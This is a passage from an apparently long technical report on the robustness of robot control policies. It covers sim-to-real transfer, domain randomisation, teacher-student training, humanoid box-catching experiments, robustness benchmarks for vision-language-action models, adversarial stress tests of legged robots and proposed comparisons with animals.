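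Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse, because it searches for whatever scores well in the simulator. For example, if simulated feet never slip, a policy may learn to push off so hard that a real robot would slip.

Engineers can remove some of the differences by measuring the robot and correcting the simulator. According to *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), this often works for a robot's geometry, but friction, play in the gears and motor delays are harder to get right. Better measurements are not enough when the simulator's equations are wrong. The survey *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) gives the example of the four-legged robot ANYmal. In 2019, researchers replaced the equations for its motors with a neural network that had learned how the motors behave. Policies trained in this simulator worked on the real robot without further training,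 and could get it up after a fall.

### The average world and the worst one

Domain randomisation deals with the differences that remain. Let ξ stand for one complete set of simulator settings, such as friction, masses and delays, and let J(π, ξ) be the score that policy π earns in that world. An engineer chooses a probability distribution p over the settings. Training then looks for the policy that maximises

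average of J(π, ξ) over worlds ξ drawn from p

In practice, the program draws new settings for each training run. The alternative from *robust control*, a branch of engineering, is to maximise the score in the worst world:

minimum of J(π, ξ) over all worlds ξ in the range

The two goals can favour different policies. Suppose a robot can walk in two ways and trains in ten equally likely worlds, one of them icy (illustrative scores):

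| | Nine ordinary worlds | Icy world | Average | Average of the two worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast walk | 100 | 10 | 91 | 55 |
| Careful walk | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The fast walk has the better average, although it nearly always fails on ice. *An Active Learning Framework for Efficient Robust Policy Search* (2019) says the weakness of the average is that it can be close to its maximum even when the score drops sharply in some worlds. A survival test, however, would heavily penalize the falls on ice if they were fatal.

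Optimising only for the worst world works poorly if the range includes a floor too slippery to walk on. Every policy scores equally badly there, so walking better on other floors doesn't improve the worst-case score. As a compromise, *EPOpt* (2016) runs the policy in many random worlds and trains only on the runs with the lowest scores. This maximises the average score over the worst worlds, as in the last column of the table. He and Xu consider such caution worthwhile when engineers don't know the target conditions and failure is expensive, but think it wastes performance otherwise.

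### Why a wide range can make a policy cautious

Even training for average performance can produce a cautious policy. If a robot can't tell ice from carpet, it has to walk the same way on both, and the short, slow steps that keep it upright on ice waste time on carpet. Widening the range of friction in training makes this compromise worse.

*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compares three ranges of variation for a humanoid robot told to walk at a set speed. The typical error in forward speed was 0.20 metres per second with a range tuned for the robot, 0.27 with a wider range and 0.35 with a narrower one. In this test, too little variation increased the forward-speed error more than too much did, although sideways speed and turning hardly changed.

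The right range is hard to choose because the real robot may lie outside it, as *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) points out. For robots that have to move precisely, the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the important properties first and randomising only the remaining uncertainty.

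Adding the right kind of variation can also help. *HuMBLE* (2026) describes a Unitree G1, the humanoid from the dishwasher test, whose ankles were too stiff when its policy first ran on the real robot. The developers added uneven ground to the simulation, which exposed the policy to many more ankle angles and impacts.

### How memory helps

A policy can avoid the compromise if it can infer the physical conditions it is operating in. A single sensor reading may look the same on ice and carpet, but a series of readings shows how the robot responded to its last few commands.

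Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, give a small example in which memory is essential. A controller has to bring an error x to zero, and the error changes at each step by the rule

next x = a × x + correction

where a is either 1.1 or −1.1. Left alone, the error grows by 10% per step in both worlds, but in the second it also switches sides each time. Suppose the correction is a fixed number k times the present error. The error then shrinks only if a + k is between −1 and 1. In the first world, that requires k to be between −2.1 and −0.1, and in the second between 0.1 and 2.1. No number is in both ranges, so no controller of this kind works in both worlds.

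A controller that remembers one step can use

correction = −0.21 × previous x

In both worlds, an error that starts at 10, with no earlier reading, has a size of 11, 10, 8.7 and 7.5 over the next four steps. The same rule pushes in the right direction in each world because the previous error was on the same side as the present one in the first world and on the opposite side in the second.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, proved a more general result about the policy with the best average score across the simulated worlds, when that policy can use everything it has observed since the start of the task. Over a task of H steps, the gap between its real-world score and the best possible one grows no faster than roughly √H. If it grows at that rate, a task 100 times as long has about 10 times the gap, or a tenth as much per step.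 Without memory, the gap can grow in proportion to H, because the policy cannot use past observations to identify which world it is in.

The proof assumes that the real world is among the simulated ones, and that the agent can get from any state to any other within a limited time. A fall that breaks the robot violates the second assumption. When the settings vary continuously, the guarantee also depends on how often training includes worlds close to the real one. If a wider range of settings cuts the share of such worlds from 10% to 1%, the main term in the upper bound on the shortfall becomes ten times as large.

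Experiments also support the use of memory. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) found that policies with memory coped with more variation in training and transferred better to a real robot than policies without it.

### Teachers with perfect information

Learning to interpret a series of imperfect readings while also learning to walk is difficult. A simulator contains exact values for things a real robot can't measure, such as the friction under each foot, and engineers call these *privileged information*. Teacher-student training uses them to split the problem:

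1. A teacher policy receives the privileged information and learns the task by reinforcement learning.
2. A student policy receives only readings that the real robot will have, usually including recent ones. It learns to choose the same actions as the teacher.
3. The student controls the simulated robot, the teacher supplies the right action for each situation the student gets into, and the student trains on those too.
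4. Engineers put only the student on the real robot.

The third step is needed because a student's small mistakes can lead to situations the teacher never encountered. Ace's critic used privileged information to evaluate the policy during training rather than to give it actions to copy.

In a common version, called *rapid motor adaptation*, the teacher compresses the privileged information into a short list of numbers. The student learns to estimate that list from recent readings, while the network that turns the list into movements stays the same. *Dynamics Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion via Intrinsic Dynamics Head* (2026) describes this kind of training. According to He and Xu, the original 2021 version let a real four-legged robot adapt to new conditions within a fraction of a second. In this *online adaptation*, the robot's behaviour changes as its estimates change, although the network's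 connections stay fixed.

The student can only estimate what its sensors reveal. If they don't show that a patch of floor is slippery, the student can detect this only once it slips, and it still has to recover.

Estimates are also less reliable in conditions unlike any in training. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, therefore retrain the policy with real data. They run several versions of it on the real robot in the new conditions and use the recordings to correct a neural network that predicts how the robot moves. They then train the policy in that network, without more real trials. They tested this on a two-legged robot carrying up to 80% of its own weight and walking on an oiled surface. The method can't help the robot the first time it slips on such a surface, because it needs data from that surface first.

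Most of these techniques became established between 2017 and 2021, although *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) traces training with random noise in the sensors and motors back to 1995. He and Xu describe the main steps. In 2017, a network trained only on synthetic images with random textures and lighting located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. In 2019, OpenAI's robot hand manipulated a real Rubik's Cube after training in a simulation whose settings were randomized over wider ranges as the policy improved. In 2020, the four-legged robot ANYmal crossed varied terrain after teacher-student training. In 2021, simulators that ran entirely on graphics chips made training 100 to 1,000 times as fast.

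### A humanoid that catches thrown boxes

In *Reflex*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (October 2026) used these methods to teach a G1 to catch boxes thrown by a person. The robot has to stop the box with its forearms, hold it against its torso and stay on its feet. The box arrives about a second after the throw. The robot sees it only through a colour and depth camera on its torso, so the picture shifts whenever the robot moves, and its arms hide the box near the end.

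Training has three stages:

1. *Moving the body.* A policy learns to catch by reinforcement learning in simulation, using estimates of the box's position and speed. It scores points for reaching the box, holding it and moving like a recorded person.
2. *Following the box.* A network called an encoder compresses a fuller description of the box into eight numbers for the controller. The description is 20 to 60 ms old and sometimes incomplete. The encoder and controller first learn to match the actions of the first policy, then improve by further reinforcement learning.
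3. *Seeing the box.* A vision network learns to produce the same eight numbers from the last 25 images and the camera's movements. The controller no longer changes.

Training in stages saves a lot of computing because drawing camera images is slow. One graphics card simulated about 28,000 steps per second without images and about 1,500 with them. The reinforcement learning in the second stage took about 35 minutes, and would have taken roughly 11 hours with images.

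In simulation, the robot caught 85.7% of throws using its camera and 87.9% using privileged information about the box. Cutting the vision network's input from 25 images to one, which shows the box's position but not its motion, lowered success by 35.6 percentage points.

The real robot tried to catch 20 throws at each distance. Three people each did the same, making 60 human attempts per distance. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals calculated from these numbers.

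| Distance | Robot caught | People caught |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m | 65% (43–82%) | 85% (74–92%) |
| 5 m | 40% (22–61%) | 68% (56–79%) |
| 7 m | 15% (5–36%) | 28% (19–41%) |

In the first two rows combined, the robot caught 21 of 40 throws and the people caught 92 of 120, a difference that chance would rarely produce. No single row proves that people are better, because the robot's interval overlaps with the people's at each distance. Three people are also too few to represent human ability in general.

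The results also give a rough estimate of the sim-to-real gap. At 2.5 m, one version of the system caught 90% of throws in simulation, 25 percentage points more than the real robot. At 5 and 7 m, the simulated rates were 43% and 13%, almost the same as the real ones. But the simulated long throws were very fast and may have been harder to catch than the ones people made.

### The cost of a late picture

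Delay probably accounts for part of the gap at 2.5 m. On the real robot, an earlier version of the vision software took a median of 69 ms from camera to controller, not counting the motors. A box moving at 4 metres per second travels 28 cm in that time.

Jia and colleagues delayed the images in simulation to measure the effect. They also tested a controller that had trained without varied delays.

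| Added delay | Trained on varied delays | Trained without them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 88.4% | 80.8% |
| 40 ms | 83.0% | 71.7% |
| 80 ms | 60.9% | 50.8% |
| 120 ms | 32.3% | 27.0% |
| 160 ms | 19.7% | 11.1% |

Training on varied delays gave better results at every delay, but it did not make the robot much less sensitive to delay. With 80 ms added, one controller lost 27.5 points and the other 30. Jia and colleagues trained only one controller of each kind, and repeating a test could change the result by up to 6 points, so the difference between those losses is weak evidence that either controller is less sensitive to delay.

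Most of the drop in success came from the vision network, which had not been trained on delayed images. When the controller received privileged information with the same total delay, its success rate fell only from 88.3% to 76.4%.

The controller itself had learned to compensate for delay. With privileged information, it caught 91.9% of throws when the information was 60 ms old but only 82.7% when it was up to date. It seems to have learned to aim ahead of the reported position, as an animal does using an internal model, so it makes errors when the delay differs from the one it learned to handle, even if the delay is shorter.

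### Unfamiliar boxes

Jia and colleagues also changed one condition at a time in simulation, which shows how far the range of conditions covered in training explains the robot's successes and failures.

| Test | Did training cover it? | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Regular box, 34 × 26 × 22 cm | Yes | 88.8% |
| Small box, 22 × 21 × 15 cm | Nearly (smallest was 25 × 19 × 13 cm) | 25.5% |
| Large box, 46 × 41 × 32 cm | No | 39.7% |
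| Regular box weighing 2 kg | No | 77.7% |
| Black box | No | 61.2% |
| Black box, after training on many colours | Yes | 88.8% |
| Throw from 5 m | No | 43.0% |
| Throw from 5 m, after the vision network trained on longer throws | Mostly | 75.8% |

The results for colour and distance fit the idea of coverage. The robot did badly with unfamiliar colours and distances, and much better once training included them. It handled the heavy box better than this idea predicts, perhaps because catching a heavy box takes much the same movement as catching a light one.

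The failures related to box size are the most informative. The robot stopped 86% of the large boxes near its torso, so it usually reached them but failed to hold them. It also did badly with the small box, although training had included one of similar size. Privileged information barely helped, which rules out poor vision as the main cause.

Jia and colleagues found that the controller effectively ignores the box's size. The first stage used only the regular box. In the second stage, the encoder received the box's dimensions and trained on three sizes, but its eight numbers contained almost no information about size. Training on more sizes may therefore not be enough, because the policy also has to learn to detect the size and hold its arms differently for each.

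The real robot had the same weakness. It caught 20% of small boxes and 45% of large ones, while people caught 75% and 78%. People adjusted easily to the change in size, so the robot's failure to do so is a clear case of brittleness.

### Recovering from pushes that nobody demonstrated

Robots can also handle some situations missing from part of their training. In *Workhorse*, Hu, Liao and colleagues (2026) taught a G1 to carry boxes to a shelf using 2.2 hours of recordings of one person doing the task. They sometimes moved the boxes during recording but never pushed the person. Yet after every kick and shove shown, the real robot took a few steps, stayed on its feet and resumed the task. These all come from a single run, and the researchers give no success rate for the real robot.

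The system has two layers. Five times a second, a *planner* uses camera images to set target positions for the torso, hands and feet over the next second or so. A *tracker* turns these targets into joint commands 50 times a second. The planner learned by copying the recordings, and the tracker by reinforcement learning in simulation.

The robot's balance comes mainly from the tracker, which got practice in simulation that the recordings did not contain. To score well, it had to follow the recorded movements with a robot's body, starting from randomly altered poses and with varying mass and friction. Its score also depended on the feet's position relative to the torso, not their exact place on the floor, so it was free to step sideways to avoid a fall.

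Hu and colleagues do not list pushes among the tracker's training conditions, although the tracker builds on an earlier one and may have inherited some. Other humanoid controllers are trained with pushes. *X-WBC* (2026), for instance, lists pushes that randomly change the body's speed by up to half a metre per second in each horizontal direction.

A push also disrupts the communication between the layers, because it moves the robot away from the position on which the planner based its targets. The researchers prepared for this by adding errors to both layers' training data. The tracker trained with targets that drifted and then jumped. The planner received records of the robot's recent movements, altered as if the robot had strayed off course, and had to produce the movement the person originally made next.

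They tested the effect in a simulated copy of the room, with 100 attempts for each result. In half of the tests, a force of 40 newtons, about the weight of a 4 kg load, pushed the robot for one second every 5 to 10 seconds.

| Version | Success without pushes | Success with pushes | Falls with pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 77% | 64% | 15% |
| No errors added to the tracker's targets | 76% | 52% | 23% |
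| No alterations to the planner's training data | 20% | 0% | 95% |

Altering the planner's data clearly helped, even without pushes, because small tracking errors build up over a long task. But the version without the altered data also lacked some changes to the brightness and contrast of the images, so the added movement errors may not account for the whole improvement. The evidence for altering the tracker's targets is weaker. It raised success with pushes by 12 points, but with 100 attempts per version, a difference that size could be due to chance.

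The recoveries were therefore not in the human demonstrations, but the robot had practiced similar ones in training. The person demonstrated the task, and much of the practice at getting back on course came from simulation and deliberately added errors. How widely this robustness extends is unknown, because every test took place in the room where the person had recorded the demonstrations or in a simulated copy of it, and the simulated tests kept lighting, friction and mass fixed.

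## What robustness benchmarks measure and what they have found

Hu and colleagues tested their box-carrying G1 in one room, with pushes they chose themselves. Another laboratory would probably have chosen differently. A *robustness benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks and perturbations that researchers apply to many policies in the same way so they can compare the results.

### From repeated trials to a score

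Many benchmarks for vision-language-action models build on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles household objects. It might put a bowl on a plate or open a drawer. The best models complete more than 95% of these tasks when nothing changes. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, tested seven models in four steps:

1. Each model attempted 40 tasks five times without any changes. The share it completed is its *clean success*.
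2. The researchers chose 22 perturbations. These affect the camera image, the instruction, the arm's sense of its own position, its commands or the objects on the table.
3. They gave each perturbation three strengths and ran the same tasks from the same starting positions, with one perturbation at a time. This took 13,200 runs per model.
4. They calculated each model's retention:

retention = success with perturbations ÷ clean success

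The model π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, had a 97% success rate without perturbations. One of the perturbations delays its commands by one, three or five control steps, which normally last 50 ms each in LIBERO.

| Delay | Success | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 100% |
| 50 ms | 72.5% | 75% |
| 150 ms | 63.5% | 65% |
| 250 ms | 35.0% | 36% |

The model's average success rate was 57% with delays and 97% without perturbations, so its retention for delays was 57 ÷ 97, or 59%. Over all 22 perturbations, it succeeded 62.7% of the time, a retention of 65%. Retention means little without the clean score, because a policy that falls from 20% to 18% retains 90% of its success but fails 82% of the time.

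A fair perturbation also has to leave the task possible. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked this for some faults in *LIBERO-RIG* by replaying human demonstrations with the commands corrected for the fault. If the corrected replay works, a controller that compensated for the fault could do the task. They also found that in 5% of the camera tests, an object the robot needed was almost never in the moved camera's view.

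Thousands of runs can also make a result look more precise than it is, because runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Cui and colleagues had 168,000 runs at the middle strength. Their 95% confidence interval for average success was 4.7 percentage points wide with the task as the unit of analysis, but would have been only 0.4 points wide if they had treated the runs as independent.

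### What LIBERO-MOR found

All seven models lost at least a third of their success:

| Model | Clean success | Success with perturbations | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0% | 62.7% | 65% |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5% | 59.5% | 62% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 95.0% | 57.4% | 60% |
| AVA-VLA | 95.0% | 49.7% | 52% |
| CogACT | 94.0% | 58.3% | 62% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5% | 48.6% | 53% |
| UniVLA | 79.0% | 39.7% | 50% |

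The ranking changed in the middle of the table, where CogACT rose from fifth to third. The clean test was too easy to separate these models. CogACT's success rate on it was one point below AVA-VLA's, a difference of two runs in 200 that could easily be chance. With perturbations, CogACT was almost nine points ahead.

Hiding part of the camera image reduced performance the most, with an average retention of 33%. This drop does not always reflect a weakness in the policy, since the hidden part may contain the object needed for the task. Delayed commands reduced every model's performance, with retention between 42% and 59% and an average of 48%.

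Other perturbations affected some models much more than others. Adding one irrelevant clause to the instruction cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 92.5% to 0.5%, while five of the other models kept 60% to 73% of their success.

The large differences between perturbations are probably more trustworthy than the overall size of the losses. Even at their mildest, all 22 perturbations lowered π0.5's success rate by at least 21 points, including image compression that a person would hardly notice. The mildest faults in LIBERO-RIG reduced average success by only about two points. When unrelated objects were added to the table, π0.5 succeeded in 75.5% of runs with one object but 93% with five, the harshest setting. Something in the test procedure may therefore have lowered many of the perturbed scores.

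### What LIBERO-RIG found

Cui and colleagues left the LIBERO tasks alone and changed only the robot's hardware and setup. They varied eleven factors, each at five strengths. Eight models completed the full benchmark, and their average success fell from 93% with no fault to 77% at the middle strength and 51% at the highest. These are some of the results at the middle strength:

| Fault | Average success |
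|---|---|
| Scene camera moved 20 degrees around the table | 45% |
| Scene camera turned by 10 degrees | 60% |
| Robot's base moved 5 cm and turned by 10 degrees | 69% |
| Every movement command rotated by 10 degrees | 75% |
| Commands 20% too strong or too weak | 91% |
| Errors of about 1 cm in the reported hand position | 93% |

A rotated command makes the arm move in a slightly wrong direction, as happens when the camera and arm are misaligned. The first camera image looks normal, so the policy can detect the fault only from where the arm goes.

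The researchers compared OpenVLA-OFT with OFT-Plus, which has the same design but extra training on altered scenes, to see whether training on visual changes helps with such faults. The figures are averages over all five strengths.

| Fault | Included in the extra training? | OpenVLA-OFT | OFT-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene camera moved | Yes | 59% | 79% |
| Scene camera turned | Yes | 70% | 87% |
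| Wrist camera moved | No | 73% | 72% |
| Robot's base moved | No | 59% | 61% |
| Commands rotated | No | 67% | 66% |

The extra training did not help with rotated commands, which leave the images unchanged. It also did not help with a moved wrist camera, although that fault is visible. So the training seems to have helped only with the particular changes it included, not with visible faults in general. This comparison covers only one pair of models, but an earlier pilot by the same researchers gave a similar result. Training with moved cameras improved some camera scores, did not help with faults that affect only motion, and lowered the overall score.

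The form of a policy's commands may also affect its robustness. Most of the models output how far the arm should move from its current position, so errors in direction can build up. X-VLA instead outputs the position the hand should reach. If the arm strays, the next command still points to the same place, so the error can shrink, much as it does under feedback control. X-VLA succeeded 97% of the time with rotated commands, almost the same as without the rotation, but only 30% of the time when the scene camera moved.

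The two LIBERO benchmarks gave conflicting results for errors in the reported hand position. Chen and colleagues found these errors to be the second most damaging perturbation, with an average retention of 39%, whereas Cui and colleagues found them nearly harmless for most models. The effect may depend on where the error enters the system. When Cui and colleagues fed errors of about 2 cm to the arm's low-level controller instead of the policy, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 96% to 47%. However, Chen and colleagues describe their errors as changing only what the policy receives, so the discrepancy remains unexplained.

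### Colosseum V2 and its check on real hardware

*Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of tasks. The 28 in simulation include inserting a plug, hammering a nail and passing a bottle between two arms. The 19 perturbations change colours, lighting, camera position, wording, and the size and position of objects, and one test applies them all at once.

They compared π0.5 with ACT, a much smaller model that learned only from the benchmark's own demonstrations. The drops in the table are in percentage points.

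| | ACT, one arm | ACT, two arms | π0.5, one arm | π0.5, two arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean success | 29.2% | 44.5% | 21.2% | 12.6% |
| Average drop from visual changes | 28.6 | 29.1 | 7.7 | 9.9 |
| Drop from a reworded instruction | 0.3 | 0.6 | 19.2 | 24.0 |

π0.5 coped better with visual changes, perhaps because it had already trained on a large collection of images from the web. But it also had less success to lose. The researchers reduced this problem by averaging the drops only over tasks on which a model had a clean success of at least 10%.

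Rewording the instruction barely affects ACT, but this probably isn't robustness. Morgan and colleagues suspect that ACT ignores the instruction, and its performance barely dropped even when random words replaced the text. Two models in LIBERO-RIG were likewise unaffected by errors in the arm's reported position because they never receive that information. A policy can therefore score perfectly on a perturbation by not using the perturbed input, which becomes a weakness when a task depends on that input.

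The researchers also repeated five tasks on a real robot, using a version of ACT trained on real demonstrations. Success in simulation predicted real success moderately, accounting for about half of the variation. Simulation predicted retention better, with simulated and real retention differing by 12.3 percentage points on average. This supports using simulation to compare the effects of perturbations, although the comparison covered only one kind of policy and mostly changes in appearance. The simulator doesn't reproduce soft objects or the way a surface can stick and then slip.

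### Searching for the worst case

A benchmark with a fixed list of perturbations can miss rare combinations that make a policy fail. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, searched for such combinations by training a second neural network, called an *adversary*, to push over a simulated four-legged robot. The adversary takes the robot's motion as input, outputs the next push and is rewarded when the robot falls.

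Random pushes within the same strength limit caused no falls in 1,000 trials, but the trained adversary caused a fall every time. With no falls in 1,000 trials, the chance of a fall from random pushes is probably below 0.3%, but it need not be zero. If, for example, a fall required the right one of eight directions at each of six moments, random pushes would produce that sequence about once in 260,000 attempts. An adversary could find it sooner by learning from each near-fall.

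People are not much better at finding such failures. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simulated robot with a joystick, and three managed it.

The researchers also attacked a much stronger policy, which had helped its team win a contest in underground environments. Within the limits they set, no single type of attack (pushes, misleading steering commands or sensor errors) could topple the robot, but any two together could. They confirmed on the real robot that a combination of commands and sensor errors could topple it, using sensor errors about as large as those it sometimes makes on an ordinary indoor floor. Retraining against the adversary made the robot much harder to topple without making it walk noticeably worse.

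As with the tentacled snake, a successful attack shows that a weakness exists but not how often it matters. An adversary chooses the worst moment to disturb a robot, while disturbances from rough ground aren't timed to make it fall. The adversary's success rate therefore doesn't measure the robot's chance of falling in ordinary use.

More recent work supports the idea that where and when a disturbance occurs can matter more than its total size. In *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), a simulated wheeled robot still reached its goal when errors affected all its sensor readings equally, but failed when the same amount of error was concentrated on readings from straight ahead. In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) penalized their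 adversary for each intervention, so it learned to act only at vulnerable moments. They argue that constant interference teaches a robot to move too cautiously instead of fixing its weaknesses.

Other searches look for many different failures instead of the single worst one. *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) describes a program that evolves terrains to make a walking robot fail in different ways. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) reports that small changes to an object's shape can cause catastrophic grasping failures that standard tests miss.

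Such searches can be practical when tests are expensive. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) found varied failures of a four-legged robot's controller with 30 tests, choosing 20 of them based on earlier results. The controller counted as failing if it followed the commanded speed badly, even if the robot did not fall. To avoid breaking robots, *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) uses edited camera images to predict which changes in a scene will worsen a policy's performance. It checked these predictions for twelve kinds of change in more than 500 trials on real robots.

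### What the designers leave out

A robustness score depends on how much weight the benchmark's designers give each perturbation. Ten of the 22 perturbations in LIBERO-MOR are visual, so they make up 45% of the score. If the five groups of perturbations counted equally, π0.5's success rate would rise from 62.7% to 66.3%. Testing one perturbation at a time also misses combinations like those that toppled the four-legged robot.

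The range of conditions a benchmark tests also matters. The humanoid walking benchmark in *What the Elevation Map Cannot See* (2026) includes stairs, stepping stones, pushes and sensor errors, but at its standard strength the friction coefficient varies from 0.4 to 1.0, which leaves out most icy surfaces. *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (2026) notes that conventional walking controllers usually have no explicit measure of how much disturbance they can withstand, so engineers often assess robustness only after deployment.

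For reaction speed, the biggest gap is that the objects in LIBERO don't move unless something touches them. Cui and colleagues found that delaying commands by 400 ms cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 97% to 1%, the worst result of any fault they tested. They left delay out of the score because software could fix the problem by letting the arm settle before the model planned its next movement. That is reasonable when a bowl is sitting on a table, but a robot that is falling over doesn't have time to settle before its next movement.

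### Tests with moving targets

*VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes versions of LIBERO tasks in which some of the objects move. The robot has to drop a package into a moving basket, put a bowl on a moving plate, take a bowl from a moving cabinet or open the cabinet's drawer. When the targets moved at 0.1 metres per second, a computing delay of 100 ms reduced the success rate from 71.5% to 40.5% on one task, but only from 86.5% to 74.0% on another.

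For a robot that stops to compute and then carries out several actions, the average age of the picture it acts on is

(number of actions − 1) ÷ 2 + computing delay

measured in control steps. With five actions of 50 ms each and no computing delay, the average age is two steps, or 100 ms, in which the target moves 1 cm. A delay of 100 ms doubles the age to 200 ms and the distance to 2 cm. That matters more for placing a bowl in the middle of a plate than for dropping a package into a wide basket. The pauses cause further trouble in tasks that need continuous motion.

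Wen and colleagues found that other benchmarks with moving objects either ignore computing delay, tie it to particular hardware, or test it on few policies and tasks. Training on moving objects can create a weakness. The model in *DynamicVLA* (2026) learned from a large set of scenes with moving objects. When Wen and colleagues tested it on new arrangements, it swung back and forth as if chasing a fast target, even when the object was still.

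These tests are still easy compared with what animals handle. The targets follow smooth loops at a constant speed of at most 0.2 metres per second, while a thrown box can travel 20 times as fast. A policy could do well by predicting steady motion, even if it couldn't respond to a surprise.

### A matched test for animals and robots

None of these benchmarks includes an animal, so they can't show whether a robot is as robust as a dog or a guinea fowl. Jia and colleagues came closer to a direct comparison by throwing the same boxes to people and a robot. Researchers could test balance recovery in a similar way by having guinea fowl and two-legged robots travel along a runway with hidden drops, sideways pushes and slippery patches.

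The same disturbance is not equally hard for bodies of different sizes. One solution is to make drops proportional to leg length, speeds proportional to √(g × leg length), and times proportional to √(leg length ÷ g). The guinea fowl in the hidden-drop experiment had legs about 21 cm long. For a robot with 70 cm legs, the equivalent conditions would be:

| Condition | Guinea fowl | Robot |
|---|---|---|
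| Running speed | 1.5 m/s | 2.8 m/s |
| Hidden drop | 8.5 cm | 29 cm |
| Change in speed from a push | 0.29 m/s | 0.52 m/s |
| Equivalent recovery time | 100 ms | 184 ms |

The force of a push depends on how long it lasts:

force × duration = body mass × change in speed

*BAT* (2026) compares humanoid controllers by the largest push they can withstand, with results from 80 to more than 200 newtons. These figures are hard to compare with an animal's unless the researchers also report the push's duration and the body mass. For example, a push of about 180 newtons lasting a tenth of a second would change a 35 kg robot's velocity by about 0.5 m/s. Testers could make pushes repeatable by using a falling weight, as in *Booster Gym* (2025), where a 10 kg weight dropped from 1 m away struck a humanoid stepping in place.

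Animals and robots also need to be judged by the same definition of success. *ADP* (2026) counts a humanoid as having fallen if its torso hits something, its body drops below a set height or it tilts by about 53 degrees. Recovery time ends when its speed and tilt are back within set limits. Researchers could make the same measurements from video of a bird, adjusting the limits for its size and normal posture. They should report times in milliseconds as well as times scaled for body size, because a predator's strike is no slower when its prey is larger.

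Experience is harder to match, because a robot's developers can list every disturbance in its training, but nobody knows how often a bird has slipped or tripped. Testers could announce some disturbances in advance and keep others secret. They could then analyse first attempts separately, since guinea fowl handle a visible drop better after practice. The secret disturbances would have to be new to the birds as well, such as a floor that suddenly tilts.

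The test would need far more trials than most animal experiments. Distinguishing a 90% recovery rate from an 80% rate with reasonable confidence takes about 200 trials in each group. At two or three drops per bird, that means 70 to 100 birds per group. The researchers would also need padding or a harness. They couldn't ethically search for the worst possible fall in animals, as they can in a simulated robot.

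If a robot matched the birds' retention on the announced disturbances but did much worse on the secret ones, its robustness would depend on having practised the announced disturbances.

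## Whether richer training environments can supply animal-like robustness

A robot that copes only with disturbances it has practised could still be very robust if it had practised enough of them. Practice in simulation is cheap, so many researchers are trying to make the simulated worlds richer. "Richer" can mean at least four things:

| What varies | Examples |
|---|---|
| Physics and appearance | Friction, loads, delays, lighting, backgrounds |
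| Tasks | Objects to pick up, movements to follow, goals to reach |
| Other agents | Opponents, partners, people who get in the way |
| Bodies | Leg length, number of joints, a damaged knee |

A robot can have plenty of one kind of variety and none of another. It might practise in 1,000 different kitchens without ever slipping on a floor. The hope that richer training will make robots as robust as animals rests on four premises:

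1. Agents become robust through exposure to variation.
2. Training can cover the variation that matters.
3. Policies generalise or adapt to cases between those they trained on.
4. The robot's body can carry out the response.

### Programs that invent their own challenges

Early work explored whether a program could produce the variety by itself. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, built one that makes up obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker in a two-dimensional world. The courses contain gaps, stumps and rough ground. The program repeats three steps:

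1. It alters existing courses to make new ones, and keeps those that look hard but learnable.
2. Each course has its own neural network, which practises controlling the walker there.
3. From time to time, the program tries the networks on other courses. A network that beats the one already there replaces it.

POET solved courses that a network could not learn by practising on them from scratch or by working through a direct series of gradually harder versions. Moving networks between courses was essential, because skills learned on one course were sometimes a good starting point for another. But POET produced a set of networks, each specialised for its own course, so it does not show that varied training makes a single network robust.

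In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained one agent on a huge range of tasks. Their simulated space, XLand, combines three-dimensional landscapes with simple games and up to two other players. A goal might be to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. A program kept adjusting the mix of tasks to the agent's progress, which worked better than drawing tasks at random. Each generation of agents also helped train the next and gave it new players to face.

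The final agent scored in every held-out task that a person could solve. It also played Capture the Flag well, although that game was not among its 700,000 training games. About 30 minutes of extra training could greatly improve its performance on a new task. In unfamiliar tasks, it sometimes adapted by experimenting until it found something that earned a reward.

Scoring at all is an easy standard to meet, however. XLand varied the landscapes, goals and players but kept the rules of movement the same, so the agent learned nothing about recovering from a slip. An adversary like the one that learned to push over a four-legged robot is a more useful opponent for learning to recover.

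### More scenes with the same amount of practice

If exposure to variation produces robustness, spreading the same amount of practice over more environments should increase it. *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds* (Choi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a robot arm that had to pick up a named object and put it on another. A language model designed 100 tabletop scenes, and a generative program built them with different objects and backgrounds.

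A vision-language-action model was first trained on recordings of real robots, then trained further by reinforcement learning in some of these scenes. The total amount of reinforcement learning was the same regardless of the number of scenes, so with 50 scenes each one received a fiftieth of it. The table gives averages over three runs.

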